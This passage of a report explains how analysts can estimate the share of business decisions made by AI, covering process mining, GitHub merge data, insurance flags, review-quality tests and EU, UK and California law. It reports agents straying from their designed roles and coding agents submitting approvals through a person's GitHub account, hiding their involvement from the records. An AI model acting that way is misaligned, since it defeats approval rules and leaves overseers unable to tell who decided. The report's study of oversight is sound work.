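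In tests on three programming tasks, AgentLoupe increased completion times by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues did not measure how often it attaches a wrong label or misses one, so nobody can yet correct a count for its errors. The labels stay in the kernel of one machine, so a purchasing system on another company's servers would not receive them. The labels lead back only to a model call, so an analyst would need a separate record to find out whether Ana had typed the prompt.

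### The same agent can take different paths

An AI agent's runs can depart from its design, so the design alone does not show who acted. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) used process mining to check whether runs followed the design. They built a calculator from three AI agents and gave it the same calculation, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, 290 times. They treated each run as a case and each tool call as an event. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic to a calculator agent, which had the tools, but in most runs the manager used the tools itself.

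Giving the manager agent an explicitly empty list of tools did not completely stop it from doing another agent's arithmetic. It stopped only after the researchers also tightened the written instructions. This lapse does not affect an estimate of the AI share, because AI did the work either way. A similar lapse would matter if an agent was supposed to consult a person but sometimes went ahead alone. The analyst should therefore classify each decision from its own trace.

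Moshkovich and colleagues ran another AI calculator five times on each of 50 problems. On ordinary mathematical expressions, its accuracy did not vary between runs, but the paths it took did, scoring 63% on the researchers' measure of variability. Checking only the results would not have revealed those differences. Both experiments used toy tasks and models from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a business agent would stray in 2026.

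Rare paths are also easy to miss. If an agent takes a path with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Fournier and colleagues use this to work out how many runs a test needs. For a path taken 1% of the time, 299 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If an invoice agent fails to ask for approval 1% of the time, a company that watches 50 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing the failure.

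### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that companies use in recruitment. The requirement probably would not cover Ana's invoice agent.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An analyst should check whether the duties were in force during the period under study before expecting a company to have the logs. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so an analyst estimating AI's share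 of decisions over a full year may find that the company has deleted the logs from the first half.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly describes what logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, without specifying which fields they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, for which the Act lists required fields, including the identity of the people who verified the results. It has no such list for credit decisions. The Act does require human oversight of high-risk systems, but TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* notes that the OpenTelemetry conventions have no event for recording that oversight took place. A lender could therefore log every output of its credit model and still be unable to tell whether a person reviewed an output or only approved it.

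## Reconstructing decisions from events with process mining

Business logs and agent traces record steps, most of which are not decisions, so an analyst must identify the decisions before counting them. To do this with process mining, the analyst groups related events, uses software to work out the process they follow, finds the branch points where cases take different paths, and keeps those where the organization made a choice. The analyst then records what type of actor made each decision. Software can do much of the work of finding the branch points, but identifying which are decisions and who made them requires knowledge of the organization.

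### Gathering the events

Van der Aalst points out in *No AI Without PI!* (2025) that the records of one process may be spread over dozens of systems and tables, and that combining them can take a long time. He also warns against assigning every event to a single case. Doing so can inflate the count of decisions. If a clerk approves one payment that covers three invoices, and each invoice is a case, the approval appears three times. An object-centric log avoids the duplication, but the analyst still has to find out whether the clerk considered the invoices separately.

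Extraction can also leave decisions out. For *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) extracted 21,488 events from eight years of an open-source project's GitHub records. Their extraction tool did not read pull requests, in which programmers propose changes for others to accept. The log covered issues, code changes and user accounts, so anyone counting decisions to accept pull requests would have had to collect that data separately.

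### Finding the branching points

Rozinat and van der Aalst's *Decision Mining in ProM* (2006) gives a worked example, which their longer report, *Decision Mining in Business Processes*, covers in detail. An insurer registers a liability claim, makes either a full check or a check of the policy alone, and evaluates the claim. It then either rejects the claim or approves and pays it, and closes the case.

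Discovery software compares the order of steps across many such claims. Registration leads to either the full check or the policy check, never both, so the software draws a branch there. Approval and payment occur in the same claims, so it draws them as parallel steps. The finished model has three branching points, one before the check and two after the evaluation. The evaluation is followed by two because approval and payment each have their own path and a rejection replaces both.

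### Which branches are decisions

The decision to approve or reject the claim is made in the evaluation, which is not a branching point in the model. The two branches after the evaluation are not decisions, because both follow the status that someone has already recorded.

Some branches involve no choice by the organization. Rozinat and van der Aalst describe a survey process in which a case either continues with an answer or times out and repeats some earlier steps. Which happens depends on whether the people surveyed reply.

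The insurer's choice between the two checks is harder to classify because it is about how to handle the claim rather than whether to pay it. An analyst can reasonably include or exclude such choices, as long as they state in the report which they did.

In this invented example of eight claims, a rule engine chose every check. An AI model, without human input, evaluated the claims that had only a policy check, and clerks evaluated the rest.

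| Claim | Amount | Policy | Check | Evaluated by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Normal | Policy only | AI model | Paid |
| 2 | 350 | Normal | Policy only | AI model | Paid |
| 3 | 620 | Normal | Full | Clerk | Paid |
| 4 | 900 | Normal | Full | Clerk | Rejected |
| 5 | 1,500 | Normal | Full | Clerk | Rejected |
| 6 | 300 | Premium | Policy only | AI model | Paid |
| 7 | 800 | Premium | Policy only | AI model | Rejected |
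| 8 | 1,200 | Premium | Policy only | AI model | Paid |

The model evaluated five of the eight claims, so its share of evaluations is 63%. If the analyst also counts the eight choices of check, which fixed rules made, the share falls to 5 out of 16. Someone who counted every branch would get a third answer, because each claim passes three branching points and each evaluation affects two of them:

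| What the analyst counts | Made by AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Evaluations and choices of check | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| Every branch | 10 | 24 | 42% |

The first two figures answer different questions. The 42% is simply wrong, since it counts each evaluation twice.

### Learning the rule behind a branch

Decision mining is used to find the rule that separates the cases taking one branch from those taking another. Rozinat and van der Aalst treat this as a classification problem. Each past case is an example labeled with the branch it took, and the attributes recorded before the branch are the possible explanations. For the choice of check, these are the amount, the type of policy and the customer number. The claim's status is excluded because nobody had recorded it yet.

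A decision-tree algorithm then splits the cases by whichever attribute best separates the branches, and repeats this until further splits no longer improve the separation. For the eight claims, guessing "policy only" every time gets three wrong. Splitting by policy type groups the three premium claims, which all had the simpler check. Among the five normal claims, those for 200 and 350 had the simpler check and those for 620, 900 and 1,500 had the full one. The rule is therefore a full check if the policy is normal and the amount is above some limit.

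That limit is 500 in Rozinat and van der Aalst's example, but any limit from 350 to just under 620 would fit these eight claims. The customer number would be a worse guide because it would not help with a ninth claim, even though it sorts these eight perfectly if each comes from a different customer.

Even when a rule fits every case, an analyst cannot tell from it what type of actor made the decisions, because a rule engine, a clerk who follows the handbook and an AI model trained on past claims could all produce the same table. Exceptions are more informative. If a premium claim for 1,000 got a full check, a clerk might have overruled the system, the choice might have depended on something missing from the log, such as a suspicious photograph, or the entry might be a recording error. An analyst can pick out such claims and ask the staff about them.

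Complications in real processes affect both the count and the rule. When a step leaves no event, the method searches ahead for the next recorded step that belongs to only one branch. If the branches rejoin before it finds one, it drops the unrecorded path from the analysis. Different steps may also share a name in the log, and the method then searches further ahead for a distinctive step.

Loops make decisions harder to count because the same events can represent different numbers of decisions, depending on the process model. Suppose a claim's history shows a full check, then a policy check, then another full check. If the branching point is inside the loop, all three checks reflect choices made there. If the loop starts after the branching point, only the first check does. If the branching point is the choice to repeat the loop, only the second and third checks do.

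### Finding the step that settled the outcome

Instead of starting from branches, Goossens, De Smedt and Vanthienen (2024), in *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data*, start from changes in the data. Their algorithm, IODDA, needs a log that states which attribute of which object each event changed. It works in three steps:

1. For each activity, it lists the attributes that the activity changes often enough to be possible outcomes, and the attributes that might influence them.
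2. It keeps the earlier attributes that correlate with an outcome and tests whether a predictive model can reproduce the outcome from them. If so, it repeats the search for whatever determined those attributes.
3. It merges overlapping results into a diagram of which decisions feed into which, with the rules for each.

Goossens and colleagues tested IODDA on an artificial log of 800 events about publishing books. It correctly found that a book's quality rating depended on the reviewer's score and on how many books the author had already published. The score is an attribute of the book and the number of published books is an attribute of the author, so a log organized around only one type of object might have lost the connection. A second artificial log covered customer orders, where an order's value was the quantity multiplied by the product's price. That log contained only one product, so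 the price never varied, and IODDA found that value depended only on quantity.

The algorithm is attractive for counting decisions mainly because it identifies the activity that sets the outcome. In the insurance example, this should be the evaluation rather than the two branches after it, and the analyst could then look up the account recorded for that activity. But IODDA does not find branching points, and its results depend on several thresholds the analyst must choose. Goossens and colleagues also had no suitable public log from a real organization to test it on.

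### Who starts and who merges code changes

The account recorded on the deciding step shows who carried out the decision, but someone else may have made it. Chung and Hassan (2026) ran into this problem in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, a study of 29,585 GitHub pull requests made with five AI coding tools. GitHub records which account merged each pull request, meaning accepted it into the existing code.

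Chung and Hassan started with 33,600 pull requests. They dropped 4,000 whose records showed neither a merge nor a closure, and 15 with no code change. They defined the process in advance instead of discovering it from the log. In their model, a pull request is created, may go through review and revision, and is then merged or closed. They counted the account that made the first code change as the initiator and the account that merged the pull request as the approver.

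To assign each account an actor type, the classifier first checked GitHub's own account type and labelled every "Bot" as an agent. It then labelled any other account as an agent if its name contained "bot", "copilot", "devin", "cursor", "codex", "openai" or "claude", and treated the rest as human. Compared with GitHub's account types where these were available, the classifier was wrong 0.36% of the time, always by labelling a human account as an agent.

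| Tool | Pull requests | Started mostly by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tools | 20,857 | People (at least 95.6%) |
| Devin | 4,229 | Agents (at least 96%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,862 | Agents (at least 96%) |
| Cursor | 1,299 | Agents (at least 96%) |
| Claude Code | 338 | People (at least 95.6%) |

Accounts classed as agents performed only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. A person had completed a review before 33 of these merges, so Chung and Hassan attribute those decisions to the reviewer and treat the bot as only the executor.

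The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have decided to merge them, but a person may equally have set up the repository to merge changes automatically once they passed their tests, and the log would look the same in both cases. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper bound on the number of merges that agents decided on their own. That is 0.07% of all pull requests, or about 0.09% of those merged.

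This bound covers only agents that use recognizable accounts. If an agent merges a change through a programmer's login, GitHub lists the account as an ordinary user, and the classifier labels it the same way. The 0.36% error rate cannot include such misclassifications, because the test used GitHub's account type as the correct answer.

Agents often work through people's accounts. Farrag (2026) reports in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, whereas Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and usually Cursor open them under the developer's own account. Chung and Hassan used the first code change, rather than the account that opened the pull request, to classify who started the work, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, some work they classed as started by people may have been started by agents.

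A merge by a person's account also does not mean that a second person reviewed the change. For OpenAI's tools, 76.5% of pull requests went from development to their final outcome with no recorded review. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that submitted the pull request also merged it for 78% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 58% of people's. The programmer may have read the agent's code before submitting it, but GitHub would not record that.

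The data are also old for a study of AI agents. About 92% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, based on Chung and Hassan's quarterly figures. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) reports that, since September 2026, Copilot has been able to submit approvals that count toward a repository's required number, though the feature is off by default.

### Agents that approve through a person's account

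More recent data from one company suggest how much a classifier based on accounts can miss. Adam Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a credit-analysis software startup, ran many Claude Code agents through a personal GitHub login. None of the company's agents had its own account. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines 263 merges into the company's main code between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding those of a bot that updates software components. All 263 met the company's rule that someone other than the author must approve each change, but in 71 (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

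GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. The agents' involvement is known only because Manji matched saved transcripts of their sessions to GitHub's records. Over a slightly longer period starting on 28 September, agents or their scripts carried out at least 310 of the 317 merges by the same account. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. Chung and Hassan's classifier would probably have labelled all 317 merges as human.

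Even the transcripts do not show who made each decision. Manji made some of the approval decisions and had an agent submit them, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which. AI may therefore have decided anywhere from none to all of the 71 approvals. Two engineers approved the other 192 merges. One of them also used agents to review code, but reported checking the agents' findings and making the final decision personally.

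The 27% comes from one small company, studied by the person whose account is in question, so the figure may be quite different elsewhere. It still shows that Chung and Hassan's 0.07% cannot serve as an upper bound for teams whose agents share people's logins.

### Insurance claims flagged by AI, by staff or by both

*AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,743 claims handled over five months in one line of business at If P&C, an insurer in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Staff and an AI model did the same task in parallel, which makes their contributions easier to separate. Both looked for "claim parts" that need special treatment, whose exact nature the company keeps confidential. Claim handlers worked as before, while a version of GPT-4o read the claim descriptions and notes. The handlers flagged 68 claims and the model flagged 1,034.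 Specialist investigators then chose which to pursue and opened 26 investigations.

The object-centric log linked each investigation to the claim, the employees and the AI model involved. Khayatbashi and colleagues used an operation called unfolding, which splits one activity into two according to the objects linked to it. They first separated the investigations with a link to the AI model from those without one, and then did the same for claim handlers:

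| Who flagged the claim | Investigations |
|---|---|
| AI and staff | 18 |
| AI only | 5 |
| Staff only | 3 |

The AI flagged 23 of the 26 claims, but each flag was a recommendation. A human investigator decided whether to act on it, so the AI share of decisions to investigate is zero. Investigators had opened some of the 23 investigations before the model scanned the claim, so the flag could not have prompted them. To measure AI's influence on decisions, an analyst therefore has to check the order of events as well as the links between them.

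There are too few claims to show whether the AI or the staff did better. Eight claims were flagged by only one of them, and these split five to three. A fair coin tossed eight times gives a split at least that uneven 73% of the time. Investigators also picked the 26 claims they considered most important, so the sample was not random.

It is also unclear how many of the AI's flags were right. The company's earlier analysis found that handlers identify about 70% of real claim parts. If that held here and all 68 of their flags were correct, only about 97 claims would have needed a flag, and most of the AI's 1,034 would be false alarms. But experts at the company thought the AI's total was about what they would expect, which would mean that handlers missed nearly all the claims that needed a flag. The log doesn't show which estimate is right, because nobody investigated most of the flagged claims.

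### Choices that never become branching points

The investigators did not investigate 1,011 of the claims the AI flagged. They may have looked at some and decided not to pursue them, and they may never have read others because the company had too few investigators. A process model can show that these claims went no further, but not whether anyone decided to drop them.

Decisions that prevent a case from opening leave even less evidence. An organization usually assigns a case identifier when it registers an application or complaint. If an AI filter discards a complaint as spam before registration, or a bank's website steers someone away from applying for a loan, there may be no case. Such filters could make thousands of decisions a day without adding a branch to the process model.

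Process models also omit options that nobody offers, because discovery software can draw only the paths that past cases took, just as IODDA could not detect the effect of a price that never changed. If an insurer never offers to repair a damaged car instead of paying for it, the process model will contain only payment and rejection. Similarly, if an AI model selects three loans to show each applicant, the log may record which one the applicant picked but not the AI model's choice to leave out all other loans.

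When people make a decision in a meeting, the log usually shows only the result and who entered it. For example, a committee might read an AI-written analysis, agree to cancel a customer's policy, and ask an administrative assistant to update the system. The log would show the cancellation under the assistant's name and would not mention the committee or the AI.

Even when a decision reaches the log, part of it may be missing. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged through Manji's account before anyone fixed the figure.

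These gaps can bias an estimated AI share in either direction. The estimate will be too high if most of the missing decisions are ones that people make in meetings, and too low if most are ones that AI filters make before a case opens.

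## Testing whether human approval involved human judgment

The imaginary lender's AI share could be 25% or 37%, depending on whether its clerks considered the 1,200 AI recommendations they approved. The log does not show whether they did, just as the records in the GitHub study did not show whether a review was brief or careful. Other records and some simple tests can help, but all of them can mislead.

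### Time spent on each case

The most obvious evidence is how long the reviewer looked at the case. Many logs contain only the gap between the recommendation and the approval, which is mostly waiting time. In the invented loan trace, the gap was more than two and a half hours, but the clerk probably spent most of it on other work. Records of when the reviewer opened and closed each case are better. Without them, an analyst can use the time since the same clerk's previous approval, though a clerk who reads twenty files before approving them all together would wrongly look careless.

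A very short review time is much stronger evidence that the reviewer didn't exercise judgment than a long one is that they did, because a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. The best-known example is Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that fifty took ten seconds.

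At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. This is an average, so the doctors could have spent two minutes on 1% of the claims and no time on the rest. But the average limits how many claims received real attention. At most 2% can have received a full minute, because 2% of 60 seconds is 1.2 seconds. In general, the share of cases that took at least *t* seconds cannot exceed the average time divided by *t*.

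Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was incorrect to describe PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. According to the company, the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and nobody is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) includes a later statement in which Cigna added that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". A list of accepted pairings seems closer to fixed rules than to an AI model. If the doctors added no judgment of their own, these denials would therefore raise Cigna's automation rate but not its AI share.

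Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors controlled it. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling does not establish what the doctors did, because it concerned Cigna's motion to dismiss the case, which the judge granted in part (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). Hilton reports that three plaintiffs lost their standing to sue over PxDx denials after a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not denied their claims. They had no evidence to the contrary, which suggests that outsiders have difficulty telling which process produced a decision.

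The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, when the two sides filed the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

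### Whether the reviewer opened the file

Many systems record which account opened a document and when. If a clerk approved a recommendation without opening the application, and the approval screen showed only the applicant's name and the proposed outcome, the clerk cannot have reviewed the application. ProPublica's sources described a similar process at Cigna. They said that doctors never saw patient records, and that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

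The same evidence is much weaker if the approval screen displays income, debts and missed payments, since a clerk could judge many applications from that screen alone. An analyst therefore needs to see the screen the clerk used. Access logs also can't show whether anyone read an opened file, and some software opens the next file automatically as a clerk moves down the queue.

### How often people override the recommendation

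The override rate is the share of recommendations that people change. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests tracking it over time, along with how long people have to decide. Most organizations that log the recommendation and the final outcome can calculate it with little effort.

A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose two lenders each have 1,000 recommendations, and clerks at each override 20:

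| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Errors that clerks caught | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that went through | 0 | 180 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

Lender A's clerks caught every error and Lender B's caught a tenth of them. The relationship can be written as

*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *o* is the override rate, *e* is the model's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that clerks catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. The log gives only *o*. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the clerks may have stopped looking.

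Comparing clerks can remove some of this ambiguity. If the lender assigns applications at random, all its clerks receive about the same mix of good and bad recommendations. If one clerk then overrides 6% of 1,000 recommendations and another overrides none, they must be working differently, although the comparison does not show which of them is right. The analyst should also check whether overriding takes more work than approving. If clerks have to write a justification only when they disagree, some will approve recommendations they doubt.

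### Agreement with reviewers who cannot see the recommendation

Experienced reviewers can also decide a sample of past applications without seeing the recommendation or the outcome. Overall agreement with these reviewers is a poor measure of the clerk's attention. If the reviewers reach the model's outcome in 90% of cases, a clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading the application will also agree with them 90% of the time.

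The cases where the blind reviewers and the model disagree are more useful than those where they agree. Suppose there are 40 of these in a sample of 400, and the clerks sided with the model in 38. Even if all 40 were close calls on which sensible people differ, clerks judging independently would have sided with the model in only about 20, so these clerks were probably following it most of the time.

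A lender can measure the model's influence more directly by hiding its recommendation from clerks in a random selection of live cases. If clerks refuse 96% of the applications that the model recommends refusing when they can see the recommendation, and 80% when they cannot, then seeing it changes the outcome in about 16% of those cases. Careful clerks could produce the same result if they read each file and reasonably concluded that the model's recommendation was more reliable than their own judgment. The experiment also takes more work than counting overrides, because clerks have to decide the hidden cases from scratch.

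Appeals also produce second opinions, but on a very unrepresentative group of cases. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, appealed twice. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, then an outside reviewer overturned it. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals would not show that the original decisions were sound.

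### Test cases with known errors

An organization can also place cases with deliberate errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this to identify people who are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions. Airport security has long used a version of this test, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags.

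Planting errors among the recommendations gives an estimate of *d*, the share of the model's errors that clerks catch, which can't be calculated from the override rate alone. If clerks catch 10% of the planted errors, override 2% of ordinary recommendations and never change a correct one, then the model's error rate is about 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%, which matches Lender B. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Errors that are easy to write, such as an impossible income on a loan application, are also easy to catch, while a model's real errors may look quite plausible.

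Clerks who know about the tests may become more careful, which would make the estimate too high for periods before the testing began. And *d* measures the share of planted errors that clerks catch, which can differ from the share of cases they review. If they catch 40%, they may have read two files in five, or read every file and missed the harder mistakes. The lender also has to intercept approved test cases before any real money is sent out.

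A reply to the post points out that such tests will focus on failures their designers expect. They also miss institutional reasons for poor oversight. An employee may notice an error but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a department that responds too slowly.

### Why it can be sensible to approve without checking

Empty approvals can result from reasonable deference as well as inattention. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole consider a superior who has the right to decide but must spend effort to find out which option is best. Without that effort, the superior will often do better to accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, if the two want similar things. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps formal authority.

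The same reasoning applies if the better-informed party is an AI model. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile for the lender if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *L* is the lender's loss from a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of a check. Suppose a check costs $6 of a clerk's time and catches half of all errors, and each error costs $400. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves $10 on average, so clerks should make it. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time, a check saves $4 and is no longer worth the cost. A sensible clerk would then approve everything unread. About 24 of the 1,200 approved decisions would still be wrong, and the approvals would not have changed any of them.

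Cigna's PxDx system followed a similar logic. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for a medical denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, who helped design PxDx, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. PxDx made denying those claims profitable by removing the review. This calculation includes only the company's costs, and a patient with an unexpected bill or an applicant wrongly refused by a lender might well have paid for a check.

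Clerks' formal authority still has some value because a lender could bring the checks back if the model got worse. But until then the model determines the outcomes, so approvals given without review belong in the AI share, even when everyone has behaved reasonably.

### What the law requires of the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under EU guidelines, a person's involvement must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch regulator, in guidance from July 2025, also expects that person to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch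 Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A proposed package of changes to EU law would have weakened Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped that change.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article in April 2023 to four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says Uber's software first checked for fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to examine other facts. For three drivers, Uber did not explain how these employees had influenced the outcome, and the court held that the decisions were solely automated. The fourth driver had been interviewed before losing the account, which the court accepted as plausible evidence of human involvement.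 WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver before deciding.

A written procedure was therefore not enough for the court. Its approach suits a legal dispute, where a company can be expected to support its claims. But an analyst with no evidence about a review should record it as unknown, because counting the decision as fully automated could make the estimate too high.

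The court also held that drivers' right to an explanation under the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticizes this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. This reading also gives companies a reason to add human approval to every case, so analysts should be especially cautious about approval steps that a company added to comply with the law.

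Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). In one example from the ICO's draft guidance, an attendance system flags an employee for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. The guidance treats the manager's involvement as meaningful. The regulator also tells organizations to record how the person was involved, which would give analysts much better evidence than a record of approval alone.

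California's rules on automated decision-making use a three-part test for human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. If any part is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). The agency dropped an earlier draft's coverage of technology that substantially facilitates human decisions and kept only technology that replaces them, which makes the quality of the human review far more important.

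These tests have a good deal in common, and an analyst can look for evidence on each part:

| What the person must do or have | Records that could support it |
|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | System permissions, past overrides |
| Examine the case | File access, time with the file open |
| Look beyond the model's output | Other documents opened, interviews, notes |
| Understand the system | Training records, results on test cases |
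| Act before the decision takes effect | Times of the review and the outcome |

### Reclassifying the lender's approvals

Suppose the lender's access records show that clerks opened the application before approving the recommendation in 700 of the 1,200 cases, and kept it open for at least two minutes in 300 of those. The approval screen shows only the applicant's name and the proposed outcome.

An analyst could count an approval as a review if the clerk opened the file at all, or only if the file was open for two minutes. Under both rules, reviewed cases count as human decisions and all other approvals count as AI decisions:

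| Rule for the 1,200 approvals | Reviewed by a person | Decided by AI, of 10,000 | AI share | AI share without fixed-rule cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all as reviewed | 1,200 | 2,500 | 25% | 56% |
| File opened | 700 | 3,000 | 30% | 67% |
| File open for two minutes | 300 | 3,400 | 34% | 76% |
| Treat none as reviewed | 0 | 3,700 | 37% | 82% |

If one of the two rules is about right, the evidence narrows the range from 25–37% to 30–34%. The share of applications decided without a real human review is 80% if every approval is counted as a real review, 85% under the open-file rule, and 89% under the two-minute rule.

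Planted errors could help the lender choose between the rules. If clerks caught 24 of 40 errors in files they kept open for two minutes, but only 2 of 40 in files they opened more briefly, the stricter rule would look better. Part of that difference may arise because clerks keep a file open longer when they notice something odd. The lender could allow for this by comparing clerks by how long they usually spend on ordinary files. If the clerks who usually take two minutes catch far more of the planted errors, 34% is the better estimate.

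## Automation rates that companies and agencies already report

Many organizations already calculate the share of their cases that are processed without human involvement. This rate is attractive to analysts because it covers every case in the system and may go back years. But it doesn't distinguish fixed rules from AI models, and it counts a case as human work even when a clerk approves an AI recommendation without reading it. Estimating the AI share from this rate therefore requires several pieces of additional information.

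### What each industry counts

Straight-through processing means handling a case from start to finish with no manual step. The term is familiar from payments, where a bank's system receives an instruction, checks the account details, compares the names with sanctions lists and sends the money. If a detail is missing or a name resembles one on a list, the payment waits in a queue until an employee repairs or releases it. The straight-through rate is the share of processed payments that skipped those queues.

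Health insurers call automated claim processing auto-adjudication. The claims system checks whether the plan covers the patient and the treatment, works out the price, and pays or denies the claim. It sends any claim it cannot settle to an examiner. The automation rate counts both payments and denials, so a high rate does not mean that an insurer pays readily. Under a strict definition, the denials that Cigna's doctors signed in batches would not count as automated, because a doctor was involved in each one.

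Accounts departments measure the share of invoices processed without human handling, known as the touchless rate. Software compares a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, and posts it for payment if quantities and prices agree within a set tolerance. The denominator can greatly change the rate. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices, of which 700 refer to a purchase order, and 560 of those are processed without human handling. The rate is 80% of invoices with a purchase order but only 56% of all invoices. A touchless payment may also just carry out a decision a person made earlier, as with Mario's invoice.

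| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Common exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through payments | Payments sent with no manual repair or release | Payments processed | Instructions rejected on arrival |
| Straight-through lending | Loans made with no human involvement | Loans made | Refused and abandoned applications |
| Auto-adjudicated health claims | Claims paid or denied without an examiner | Claims settled | Duplicates, claims returned for missing data |
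| Touchless invoices | Invoices posted with no manual step | Invoices received, or only those with a purchase order | Invoices without a purchase order |
| Automated benefit and tax decisions | Decisions made with no case officer | Decisions about people and companies | The agency's internal decisions |

A case normally counts as manual if a person touches it even once, so a payment on which an employee corrected one digit counts the same as one handled entirely by hand. The automation rate therefore tends to fall as the number of steps grows. If a case passes through ten steps, and each needs a person 2% of the time independently of the others, only 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰) finish without a touch. Many of those touches may be clerical, so an AI model may have decided some of the cases that the rate counts as manual.

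### Upstart's 91%

Upstart runs a US lending marketplace where AI models assess applicants on behalf of banks and credit unions. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, reports a "Percentage of Loans Fully Automated" of 91% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier. Upstart defines this rate unusually clearly, as the number of loans originated from end to end "with no human involvement required by the Company" divided by the number of all loans originated in the same period.

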